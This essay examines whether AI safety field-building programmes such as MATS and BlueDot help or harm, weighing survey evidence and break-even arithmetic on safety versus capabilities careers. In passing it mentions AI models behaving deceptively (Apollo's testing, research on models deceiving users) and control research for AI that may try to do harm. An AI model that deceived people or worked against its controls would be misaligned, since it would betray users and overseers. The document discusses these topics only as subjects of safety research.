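# Predictably good and predictably harmful capacity building in AI safety

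## What does it mean to say that some capacity building is predictably harmful?

Capacity building, also called field-building, brings more people, money, skills and institutions to a problem. Handing out bed nets is direct work on malaria, while training the people who hand them out, or raising money for their wages, is capacity building. In AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, direct work includes testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and drafting laws that bind the companies that make these models. Capacity building includes the courses, fellowships, conferences, student groups and websites that bring people into that work.

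In March 2026 Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, argued that some capacity building in AI safety is predictably very good for the world and some is predictably very bad, because much of it undoes what the rest has achieved. His view differs from that of most people who fund or run this work, who think it does a great deal of good.

These programmes vary a lot. MATS, a research fellowship that Ryan Kidd co-directs, gives aspiring safety researchers a mentor and training. It began as a part-time project of Stanford students and had about 446 alumni when Kidd was interviewed for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, runs courses, many of them online. University groups such as Harvard's hold reading groups and retreats. 80,000 Hours gives career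 advice, and LessWrong hosts public debate about AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people considering fieldbuilding jobs, counts a few dozen people working full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Public interest in AI explains some of that growth, and the guide attributes much of the rest to deliberate recruiting and training.

Whether capacity building does harm depends partly on where the recruits end up working. Safety work tries to make AI systems less likely to do great harm, while capabilities work makes them more powerful. A graduate of a safety fellowship may take a job doing either, sometimes at the same company, since the companies that build the most advanced systems also employ safety teams. People also disagree about which work belongs in which category. *What just happened?*, a critical history, argues that "alignment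 research" (roughly, research on getting AI systems to do what people want) became a way of boosting capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If so, a programme could place every graduate in a job with "alignment" in its title and still speed up the development of more powerful AI.

### Who pays, and why

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, funds a large part of this work. It is the largest funder of AI safety work, and it names Good Ventures as its own largest funding partner. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, a member of its capacity-building team, reports that the team had 11 staff in early 2026, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, many university groups, and Constellation, a shared research centre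 in Berkeley. If some of these programmes undermine others, the same donor may be paying for both.

Bergal's post is a recruitment pitch. She thinks that many of the people whom safety organisations are now hiring for research and policy jobs could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good that way. Her basic reason is the multiplier argument. Suppose you can spend a little time on direct work, or spend it persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, you nearly double your lifetime contribution. Bergal points out that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how easily people can be persuaded. She spends most of the post on persuasion, citing surveys and career stories.

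The argument also holds only if the friend's work is good for the world. Someone who persuades a friend into a harmful career has nearly doubled the harm. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this when it tells readers that believing most current AI safety work to be harmful is a valid reason to stay out of field-building, though it adds that such readers could still support the parts they like.

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Many of those people would have entered the field anyway, so BlueDot shouldn't get credit for all of their careers. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that the courses made each of them about 10 percentage points more likely to enter the field, which comes to nearly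 100 careers. Nobody has measured the 10-point figure, but the method is right.

Programmes also depend on one another, so it is hard to divide the credit among them. Adam Kaufman, a researcher Bergal interviewed, joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat the group had helped organise, applied to MATS, did his fellowship at Redwood and stayed. If any one of these had been missing, he might have a different job, so the sum of their counterfactual effects may well exceed one career.

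A programme's sign is whether its counterfactual effect is good or bad, whatever its size, once all benefits and harms are added up. If a programme leads to a hundred extra careers, we can't tell its sign until we know what those people do. Participants in the debate disagree about how to value that work before they consider any evidence. One commenter on Bergal's post held that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research, and that most comes from helping others understand what is going on with AI and what is at stake. Anyone who believes that will give little weight to a fellowship's published papers and a lot to whether its graduates leave the public better or worse informed.

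### The exchange of March 2026

The claim came up in the comments on the post. One commenter worried that capacity building creates pipelines into capabilities work and so brings powerful AI sooner. They were sure that this happens to some extent but did not know how much. Someone replied by pointing to Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), in which Kidd had tried to answer a version of this worry three years earlier. Another commenter suggested that the whole record to date was probably strongly negative if the founding of the leading AI companies counts as a result of capacity building, but was unsure whether it should count.

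Habryka thought the negative verdict plausible but far from obvious, since anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. Bergal, who posts as abergal, rejected it for reasons she called close to Habryka's.

He added in a parenthesis that his actual take was that most capacity-building work's biggest issue is that it "actively undermines" what other such work has achieved with great success. He thinks some capacity building is therefore predictably extremely good for the world and some predictably extremely bad.

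Habryka felt confident that he could say which capacity-building work would turn out quite bad in expectation and which quite good. ("In expectation" means on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.) He did not think this distinction was common knowledge. He allowed that many organisations and people in each category would have the opposite effect from the category as a whole, but said he would happily register predictions about the categories with reasonably high confidence. When a reader asked which work belonged in which category, he offered a rule of thumb about the incentives people face in the positions where a programme puts them, and warned that the way he actually classifies the work does not fit in a sentence.

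The source of the claim is a parenthesis and two short replies. Habryka gave no examples of good or harmful programmes and no probabilities, and he changed "extremely" to "quite" between his first comment and his second. It would be unfair to treat this as a finished theory, but he has publicly held a related view for some time, so it shouldn't be dismissed as a passing mood either. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he writes that his best guess is that effective altruism at large is causing large harm. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people who now work on AI safety came to the field through it before 2023.) Habryka also works in capacity building himself. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates an event venue called Lighthaven and LessWrong, which Bergal's post lists among the things that work. Both he and Bergal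 therefore have a professional stake in which capacity building people think is good.

### Three claims in one

Habryka's sentence runs together several things that could come apart:

1. The split claim: kinds of capacity building differ in sign, so that some are good for the world on average and others bad.
2. The forecast claim: an informed person can tell in advance which kinds are which.
3. The undermining claim: the bad kinds do their harm largely by damaging what the good kinds have built.

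The split claim can be true while the other two are false. In an invented case, two charities run the same summer school on AI safety, one in northern cities and the other in southern cities. Over the next ten years, the northern schools do good and the southern schools do harm, because a new AI company sets up offices across the south and hires half of the graduates there to make its models more powerful. The split claim is therefore true. The other two are false, because nobody had heard of the company when the schools opened and so nobody could have forecast the difference, and because the southern schools did harm by adding capabilities researchers, which took nothing away from the northern schools.

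Now suppose the company had announced its plans before the first southern school opened. The forecast claim would then be true, but the undermining claim would still be false. It would become true if, for example, the southern graduates, now well paid and still introducing themselves as AI safety people, assured legislators that there was little to worry about, and the legislators stopped taking calls from the northern graduates.

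A programme can undermine another and still do more good than harm. Suppose the northern schools on their own do 10 units of good, and the southern schools add 4 units through their own graduates but reduce the northern schools' good by 3. The total is 11, so the southern schools were worth having. If they reduce the northern schools' good by 6, the total is 8 and the effect of the southern schools is minus 2, even though an evaluator who followed only their graduates would report plus 4. The undermining claim is therefore the hardest of the three to check with the usual methods, because evaluators survey a programme's participants about what they did next.

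Habryka's wording implies that some capacity building is very good and some very bad because most of it undermines other capacity building. If programmes rarely damage one another, he loses his reason for believing in this split, but the split could still exist because the pipeline into capabilities work could also produce it. His wording doesn't imply that most capacity building is bad on balance. He said that undermining is the biggest issue with most of it, and something can have a serious issue and still be worth doing.

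The disagreement with Bergal is narrower than it looks. In an appendix, she accepts that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or empowering individuals who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist donor, among the substantial negatives. She also says that one can be sceptical of some of this work and excited about the rest. But she does not accept that a large class of it is bad on average, and she expects most efforts to be very positive if "thoughtful, high-context individuals" carry them out. She thinks a programme's effect depends largely on who runs it, whereas Habryka distinguishes good from harmful work largely by the kind of programme.

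### What a forecast about a class says about one organisation

To call a kind of capacity building predictably harmful is to forecast its average effect, and most programmes of that kind could still do good. Suppose that nine programmes out of ten each do 1 unit of good and the tenth does 20 units of harm. Together they do 11 units of net harm, or 1.1 per programme, so it is correct to forecast that this kind of programme is harmful in expectation, even though a programme picked at random has a 90% chance of being good. Another class could have the same average with ten programmes that are all slightly bad. Habryka's remark that many organisations will have the opposite sign to their class is compatible with many distributions between these two.

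A funder with ten applications from the first class should reject all ten if it can't tell which one is dangerous, even though the other nine would have done good, but should fund those nine if it can. The class average is a sensible starting point when a funder knows little about an organisation, and it should count for less as the funder learns who runs the programme, where its graduates go and what they do there. If programmes of the same kind differ from one another far more than the kinds differ on average, then looking at the people in charge, as Bergal does, will predict a programme's effects better than looking at its class, as Habryka does, even if his averages are right.

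Calling a programme "predictably harmful" also does not accuse the people running it of bad faith. Habryka said that the distinction is not common knowledge, so someone could run a programme in the harmful class with good intentions and good participant surveys, unaware that anyone would classify it that way. Because the forecast is about a class of programmes, one celebrated graduate or one scandal can't settle whether it is right. A fair test needs many programmes, sorted into classes before anyone knows how they turned out. Habryka offered to make predictions of that sort, but the exchange ended before he had made any.

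## How much do these programmes change what people do?

Habryka and Bergal both assume that capacity building changes what people do with their lives, which isn't obvious. People often end up in a job because of a friend, a chance meeting or whoever happened to be hiring, so a reading group or a fellowship might make little difference. If so, the programmes would mostly waste money and do little good or harm. Bergal raises this doubt herself in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and answers it with two surveys and a set of career stories.

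### The arithmetic of recruiting a friend

According to the multiplier argument, you nearly double your output by persuading an equally able friend to join you. The argument holds even if you usually fail. A year of recruiting takes up a fortieth of a forty-year direct-work career, so it is worthwhile if it raises the friend's chance of a full career in the field by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the friend would be half as productive as you, the threshold is 5 points. You also have to subtract the value of whatever the friend would otherwise have done. One reader of Bergal's post raised this objection, giving the example of people who have spent a decade feeding the homeless and may do more good by carrying on.

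Recruiting is harder to justify if powerful AI is close. Suppose only the next four years matter. A year of recruiting then takes up a quarter of your remaining working time and leaves the friend at most three years to contribute, so you need to add about 33 points, whether from one friend or from ten friends at 3.3 points each. Training shortens the friend's contribution further. When a reader asked about this, Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs a remote research programme called SPAR, used to estimate this delay at one to three years for its most promising participants, but now estimates five to nine months.

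The amount of direct work a recruiter gives up is harder to estimate, and Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with recruiting. Part of her evidence is her own career. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity building. She moved to capacity building full time because she thought that team had several times the impact, maybe ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since then.

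Bergal also asked people who know this work well but don't do it themselves for their views. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed that capacity building is underrated and said researchers should spend more of their own time on it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said that a rule of thumb against joining MATS early on "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". He didn't know how many of the researchers Bergal has in mind could start an organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it.

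Hiring figures point to the same conclusion. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. If a hundred people could fill your research post and three could fill the organising post, the field would lose little research if you moved from research to organising.

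### What people in the field credit

Between September and November 2020, Bergal's employer, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes work on risks from AI. It invited 242 people whose careers its staff and advisers thought especially valuable, and 217 completed the survey. It paid $200 for completing the form, which probably took about three hours.

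Open Philanthropy asked respondents to brainstorm everything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of similar peers, then choose the four biggest factors. It told them to look beyond effective altruism. Open Philanthropy counted 867 choices, and about 38% were a specific person, organisation, piece of writing or group. Somewhat under half of all the choices had a clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The others included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament.

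Eli Rose, who ran the survey, wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over a hundred times the impact of the rest. The answers suggested a much flatter distribution, which matters for the positive case because it means the reported effects don't come from one or two exceptional programmes.

Bergal's team ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. When asked to name, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent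 voice on the dangers of advanced AI.

These numbers are large given that respondents could name any influence, including "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Even if half of the 60% were wrong about what had influenced them, a funded programme would still have been a leading influence on 30% of respondents. The results are also more credible because the survey didn't suggest answers. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents were shown a list of 34 possible influences that included it, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences themselves.

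Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in the 2023 survey. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, and a sample drawn partly from university groups will include many people who credit those groups. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The answers mainly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. Only six people named MATS and five named the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals, an early BlueDot programme, though MATS and BlueDot are now among the team's biggest grantees. The survey is therefore much better evidence about the student groups of 2021 than about the fellowships that now receive much of the money.

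The surveys also leave out people whom the community put off entirely. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories" for this reason, and the 2023 survey has the same gap. A student group that brings ten people into the field and repels thirty will look identical in these surveys to one that brings in ten and repels nobody.

### From a nudge to a whole career

A call with 80,000 Hours may well have helped change the direction of Neel Nanda's career. Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. The call, in his second year at Cambridge, persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and put him in touch with people working in the field. He later spent a year on safety internships instead of taking the trading job.

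Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, was already in the field when he joined MATS in early 2023. He had been preparing for AI safety work since 2015, when someone handed him the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and he had a grant to do safety research. MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and a place to find colleagues, and he then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If he is right, a survey of whether graduates entered the field would miss most of what MATS did for him.

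Other effects are smaller. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner, which led to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell said he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Six months is a little over 1% of a forty-year career, but an eighth of the time available if only the next four years matter. All of these people could list a programme among their top four influences, and they would count equally in the survey.

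Bergal says that she cherry-picked the stories to some extent. They show that large effects happen, and can't show how often.

### A growing field and newer evaluations

The AI safety field had over a thousand full-time workers in 2025 and is probably still growing. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, the organisation's Dewi Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well.

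80,000 Hours credits deliberate recruiting with much of the field's growth, but the main data it offers is Coefficient Giving's survey, so the growth figures add little support beyond that survey. BlueDot's nearly 1,000 graduates in safety jobs would make up between a third and a half of the field on Erwan's estimate, though many of them would have entered it anyway.

Developments in AI now also draw some people to the field. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said that recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had triggered their interest. With so many people applying without being recruited, a programme's contribution depends more on what it does for them after they apply.

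Newer evaluations try to measure how much these programmes change what people do. Kairos, which received $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 for two years of work, searched its records and found around 80 past participants in full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations. It believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, citing surveys it ran before and after its courses and the fact that many had no contact with any other programme. It doesn't say how many people took part in total, so readers can't work out a success rate.

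MATS (2026) analysed a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025. When asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Unlike better skills, which make someone more useful in a job, a stronger CV or a reference may only help them get the job ahead of an equally good applicant.

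How much difference a programme makes by bringing someone into the field depends on how scarce good applicants are. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate is often much better than the next best. If so, getting the best one into the field matters a lot. But it also cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that senior people are scarce and that much of the published evidence is outdated or unreliable. With so many people entering research, an additional junior researcher probably adds less than the 2020 survey respondents did.

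Two other efforts only counted participants' outcomes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced over 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and provisionally found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Its author was still looking for collaborators to study how many would have been working in the field anyway. Arkose, a charity that contacted experienced machine learning professionals, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement. Arkose nevertheless closed for lack of funding. None of these evaluations compares participants with similar people who didn't take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

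Even so, it's unlikely that all of these people are wrong about their own lives. The programmes very likely change careers, often by speeding them up and sometimes by redirecting them, though nobody yet knows how many they redirect.

### Counting a career as good

All of this evidence concerns the size of the effect. The claim that the effect is good rests on a judgement that the careers are good, which the funder, Open Philanthropy, made before it sent out the forms. In 2020 it asked advisers to give each respondent a numerical weight for the expected altruistic value of their career, and used the weights to calculate which influences had done the most good. OpenAI did very well on this measure because, Open Philanthropy explains, its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their positive impact. Someone who thinks that OpenAI has made the world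 more dangerous would give many of the same answers a negative weight.

The same goes for the 2023 results. The three most common answers, university groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences, all have close ties to effective altruism, which Habryka suspects of causing large harm. He could accept every percentage and conclude that the harm is larger than he thought. (Fifteen respondents named his own organisation, Lightcone.)

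The 2020 survey let respondents say that an influence had hindered their positive impact, and for all but a few of the 34 influences such answers made up less than 10% of the points. But this shows only that few people felt held back, because someone who is doing harm without knowing it would report that the programme had helped.

Bergal does not claim that the surveys settle this. The harms she concedes, such as alienating potential sympathisers, mostly involve people outside her sample. She expects the total effect to be very positive, based on her overall assessment of what groups concerned with global catastrophic risks have done over the years. She calls this her "personal best guess" and says she has heard arguments against it, which she largely leaves aside. Her judgement deserves some weight because few people have seen as many of these projects up close, but she has also spent years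 choosing which of them to fund, which could bias her assessment.

80,000 Hours gives more explicit reasons for thinking that harm is rare. It argues that most fieldbuilding just gets people to think more carefully about their careers, that they tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that one bad introduction seldom puts them off permanently. These are fair points about the people a programme advises, but they don't address the harm Habryka has in mind. A graduate can be happy with the advice and good at the resulting job while making it harder for everyone else in the field to do theirs.

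## Do programmes for safety researchers speed up AI development?

Programmes for safety researchers probably speed up AI development, though perhaps not by much. Some graduates take jobs making AI systems more powerful, and some of them would have done something else if they had never heard of AI safety. This harm is easier to measure than most because you can usually find out where someone works. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, which has surveyed its alumni more than once.

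### Where MATS graduates work

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (finding ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to do harm), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. That is 56 respondents in safety, or 35 without the independent researchers, and one in capabilities.

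A commenter in the March 2026 exchange gave a much lower figure, 8 to 1, taken from data on how alumni careers had developed over time. The commenter was apparently Kidd, since they wrote of "our alumni".

The older figure of 1.4% is less reliable than it looks because it represents one person out of 72. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people. It then removed two who had finished the programme too late to be included in the report, and two more who hadn't answered until September 2024. Including those last two makes the figure 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS thinks this would be misleading because other alumni also answered late. Even if the 72 had been a random sample, finding one capabilities worker among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7%.

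The respondents weren't a random sample. About 85 alumni didn't answer, and those working on capabilities had less reason to answer a safety charity's survey. If 50 of the 85 were in safety and 12 in capabilities, the ratio for all the alumni would be about 8 to 1, so non-response alone could explain the gap between the two figures. Alumni also change jobs, and the newer figure presumably includes people from later programmes.

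In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his LessWrong writing, Kidd said that MATS was looking up where each of its alumni had gone, because the survey was incomplete, and would share the results separately. The 8 to 1 figure may well come from that work, but the comment didn't define either kind of role.

In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of the 446 people who had done MATS had gone on to work in AI safety, some of them on grants. If eight people went into safety for every one who went into capabilities, about 45 would have gone into capabilities, or five or six for each of the first eight programmes. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd had called one to five per programme very unlikely. Programmes have grown since then, but more people seem to have gone into capabilities than he expected.

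MATS isn't unusual in this. The provisional count of alumni from nine fellowships found around 80% still in AI safety and about 4.5% working outside the safety teams at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced systems), a ratio of about 18 to 1.

### What one safety researcher is worth

Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much good a safety researcher does compared with the harm a capabilities researcher does. Suppose a programme adds *s* safety researchers and *c* capabilities researchers. Let *v* be the break-even ratio, the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. On this count, the programme does more good than harm if

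*s* × *v* > *c*.

In 2023 Kidd estimated *v* at 5 to 10. The 2026 comment gives a figure closer to 100 but says 10 isn't crazy. With eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, the benefit is 40 times the harm if *v* is 5 and 800 times the harm if *v* is 100. If these estimates are even roughly right, the benefit of MATS far exceeds its harm.

Nobody has measured *v*. Kidd justified his 2023 estimate by saying that most capabilities researchers work on things that don't matter much, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. The 2026 comment includes no reason for the higher number.

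Another participant in the exchange based an argument on how neglected safety research is, using invented numbers of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. With those numbers, one more researcher enlarges the safety field by 0.1% but the capabilities field by only 0.01%. If a 1% increase in safety research offsets a 1% increase in capabilities research, then *v* is 10, the ratio between the sizes of the fields. A *v* of 100 would require 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, or 200,000 to 300,000 in total if Erwan is right that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. You could reach that number by counting everyone who works on AI products, but most of those people have little influence on the most powerful systems. Nobody in the exchange defended the assumption that these 1% increases offset each other.

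MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) calls the organisation's understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be". MATS wants the new analyst to work out the value of one additional fellow.

Kidd's estimate compares median researchers, but the graduates who go into capabilities may be very different from the median. One of them might work on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains much of its general ability by learning from enormous amounts of text. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects answers from 11 experts on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it. One expert thinks you can't tell much about a project from the label "capabilities". This expert worries about work that removes obstacles to very powerful AI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, but tells students not to worry, because the vast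 majority of their projects don't end up mattering much.

So someone who improves pretraining at a leading company might count for 20 median capabilities researchers. With *v* at 5, MATS would still pass, since 40 is more than 20, but it would fail if each such person counted for 50.

A few graduates can also have an enormous effect. Suppose a programme has 80 graduates in safety and ten in capabilities, and *v* is 10. The 80 then offset 800 capabilities researchers, far more than the ten the programme produced. But if one of those ten discovers a training method that speeds up the field as much as a thousand ordinary researchers would, the programme's total effect is negative. A safety graduate could do as much good, and Hobbhahn's founding of Apollo might be an example. The ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs is therefore a poor guide to the total effect, and a survey of 72 people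 will probably miss most such graduates.

### Safety jobs inside AI companies

According to Kidd, alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies generally said they worked on alignment or control, and some also ticked the capabilities box. If you think those jobs mostly help the companies build more powerful systems, then a ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role is too high.

The rule can take this into account. Let *q* be the share of the "safety" roles that should really count as capabilities work. For every nine graduates, 8(1 − *q*) are then in safety and 1 + 8*q* in capabilities, so the programme breaks even when

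8(1 − *q*) × *v* = 1 + 8*q*.

The estimated effect of MATS turns negative when *q* reaches about 81% if *v* is 5, 90% if *v* is 10, and 99% if *v* is 100. On Kidd's numbers, MATS would be harmful only if nearly all the safety jobs were reclassified as capabilities jobs. In the 2024 survey, 37% of the people in safety were independent researchers, so even if all the others counted as working on capabilities, *q* would be only 63%.

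Recent graduates may be different. Taken literally, the employment figures for 106 respondents to the MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 show about 81% at a frontier lab and nearly everyone at an AI safety organisation. Among the 18 people in the latest cohort, 94% were at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or MATS has miscoded one of them. Anyone who counts all safety work at frontier companies as capabilities work would need to know which explanation is right.

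The critics have some good arguments. Kidd himself told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". In the common analogy where capabilities research makes a plane faster and safety research steers it, knowing the plane will land where you want gives you a reason to board it and to pay for a faster engine. His example was RLHF, a method of training models on human judgements of their answers, which began as safety work and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. One of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours adds that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

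A participant in the March exchange was worried about alignment research that works on today's systems but won't carry over to systems much more capable than people. Such research could do mostly harm if it makes AI more useful now but fails when it matters most. The participant used to believe an extreme version of this view but no longer does.

Working at these companies can also change what people think. One of 80,000 Hours' experts has noticed that people there tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that much of this is due to conformity and motivated reasoning. Another wouldn't be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends with the researchers and came to think the risks were overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them when they joined. Such a person's job title may never change, so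 a careers survey would still count them as working on safety.

But if people who worry about AI refuse these jobs, the companies will keep building AI and will probably hire people who worry less. Some research also needs the newest models. Kidd thinks interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, can mostly use models from outside the leading companies, but research on supervising systems stronger than their supervisors needs access to the most advanced ones. Some of 80,000 Hours' experts see real value in having concerned people inside the companies, because they can build support for safety measures there.

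Some company safety jobs, but not all, seem to count as capabilities work. Someone who studies how models deceive their users probably does less to advance capabilities than someone who makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, though both may be on a safety team. On Kidd's numbers, MATS would still do much more good than harm if *q* were 30% or even 50%.

A critic can reach a negative verdict more easily by also lowering *v*, since someone who thinks little of safety research at AI companies will often think little of similar research elsewhere. If one safety researcher makes up for only 1.5 capabilities researchers, the result turns negative when *q* reaches 55%. If the critic thinks typical safety research does more harm than good, *v* is negative and no ratio of jobs can make the result positive. Most of the disagreement about MATS is therefore about the value of safety research, which better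 data on alumni won't settle.

### The ratio or the time left

In the March exchange, the participant who argued from neglect made an assumption they considered very pessimistic, that MATS sends 500 people into capabilities and 500 into safety. The number of capabilities researchers would then rise from 10,000 to 10,500 and the number of safety researchers from 1,000 to 1,500. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which the participant called much better.

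But AI development also speeds up. Suppose it takes 100,000 researcher-years to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. With 10,000 capabilities researchers this takes ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. With the extra thousand people, AGI arrives after about nine and a half years, and the safety researchers do about 14,300 researcher-years of work by then. If safety needs 12,000 researcher-years, it succeeds only with the programme.

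If safety research consists of tasks that people can divide among themselves, then the amount they finish before AGI arrives depends only on the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. That ratio therefore seems like the right thing to look at.

Some tasks can't be divided among more people. Kidd tried to estimate how fast the field should grow by assuming that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, or 810,000 researcher-years, that AI could make each safety researcher 30 times as productive, and that there would be about three years to do the work. This implies 9,000 researchers. Shlegeris found the calculation "a bit too wacky to be that informative", and Garrett Baker, another commenter, objected that it had no term for research that people must do in sequence. Without such a term, Baker argued, the field will always seem to have too few people.

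One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' collection makes the same point with an example. In it, a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one, and the world survives for five years after AGI arrives. Those five years are enough to solve half of the problem, so researchers must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives six months too early, they don't finish, however many of them there are, so the 500 new safety researchers can't make up for the lost time.

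So it matters a lot how much these programmes bring AGI forward. If the thousand graduates split 8 to 1 between safety and capabilities work instead of evenly, they bring AGI forward by about 40 days. The 45 or so capabilities workers implied by the MATS figures would bring it forward by about 16 days, if they are average researchers who would otherwise have done nothing to advance AI. If each does as much as 20 average researchers, they would bring it forward by about ten months. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, who also need computing power.

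Someone who thinks the hardest problems need a long sequence of insights, or that governments need years to prepare, should care about those ten months even if the ratio has improved. Bergal expects the effect to be much smaller from now on than it may have been in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risks are now putting money and effort into AI. That seems right for ordinary graduates, but it is less reassuring about those who end up working on pretraining.

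### People who would have worked on AI anyway

Kidd also defends MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* by arguing that most participants would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to select people who wanted to reduce risks from AI, and it paid less than an industry internship.

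If Kidd is right, many of the graduates in capabilities jobs aren't MATS's doing, and some of those in safety jobs are people it drew away from capabilities. But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have been doing otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment. (They could choose more than one answer.)

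The break-even rule uses the numbers of *added* researchers, which can differ greatly from the 8 to 1 ratio. Take nine graduates, eight in safety and one in capabilities. Suppose that without MATS, three would have worked in safety, two in capabilities and four in other fields. MATS has then added five safety researchers and removed one capabilities researcher, which is good whatever you think *v* is. Now suppose instead that all eight safety researchers would have worked in safety anyway, and the ninth would have worked on something unrelated. MATS has then added nobody to safety and one person to capabilities. It may also have made the eight better at their jobs, but a count of careers would leave out that benefit.

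The truth is probably much closer to the happier case, given how many alumni say the programme changed their careers. Kidd's defence is about whether people would have gone into machine learning at all, but the harm also depends a lot on which job in machine learning they get. MATS found that among the 2024 respondents who had got past a first round of interviews, 49% credited the programme with better research or technical skills and 38% with credentials that employers recognise. These help with any technical job, so someone who would otherwise have worked on a shop's product recommendations could use them to get a job training frontier models.

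One respondent said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes counting people less useful. If a programme's graduates each direct a large team of AI agents, each can do more good and more harm. *v* stays the same if AI raises the productivity of safety and capabilities researchers equally, and changes if one group benefits more.

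Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field's main plan, judged by where the money and people go, is to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. He thinks such systems might fit decades of technical work into a short period by running many lines of research at once and by working faster than people do. The faster work would help with problems that people have to solve in sequence, and an earlier AGI would then do less harm than the 20-year example suggests.

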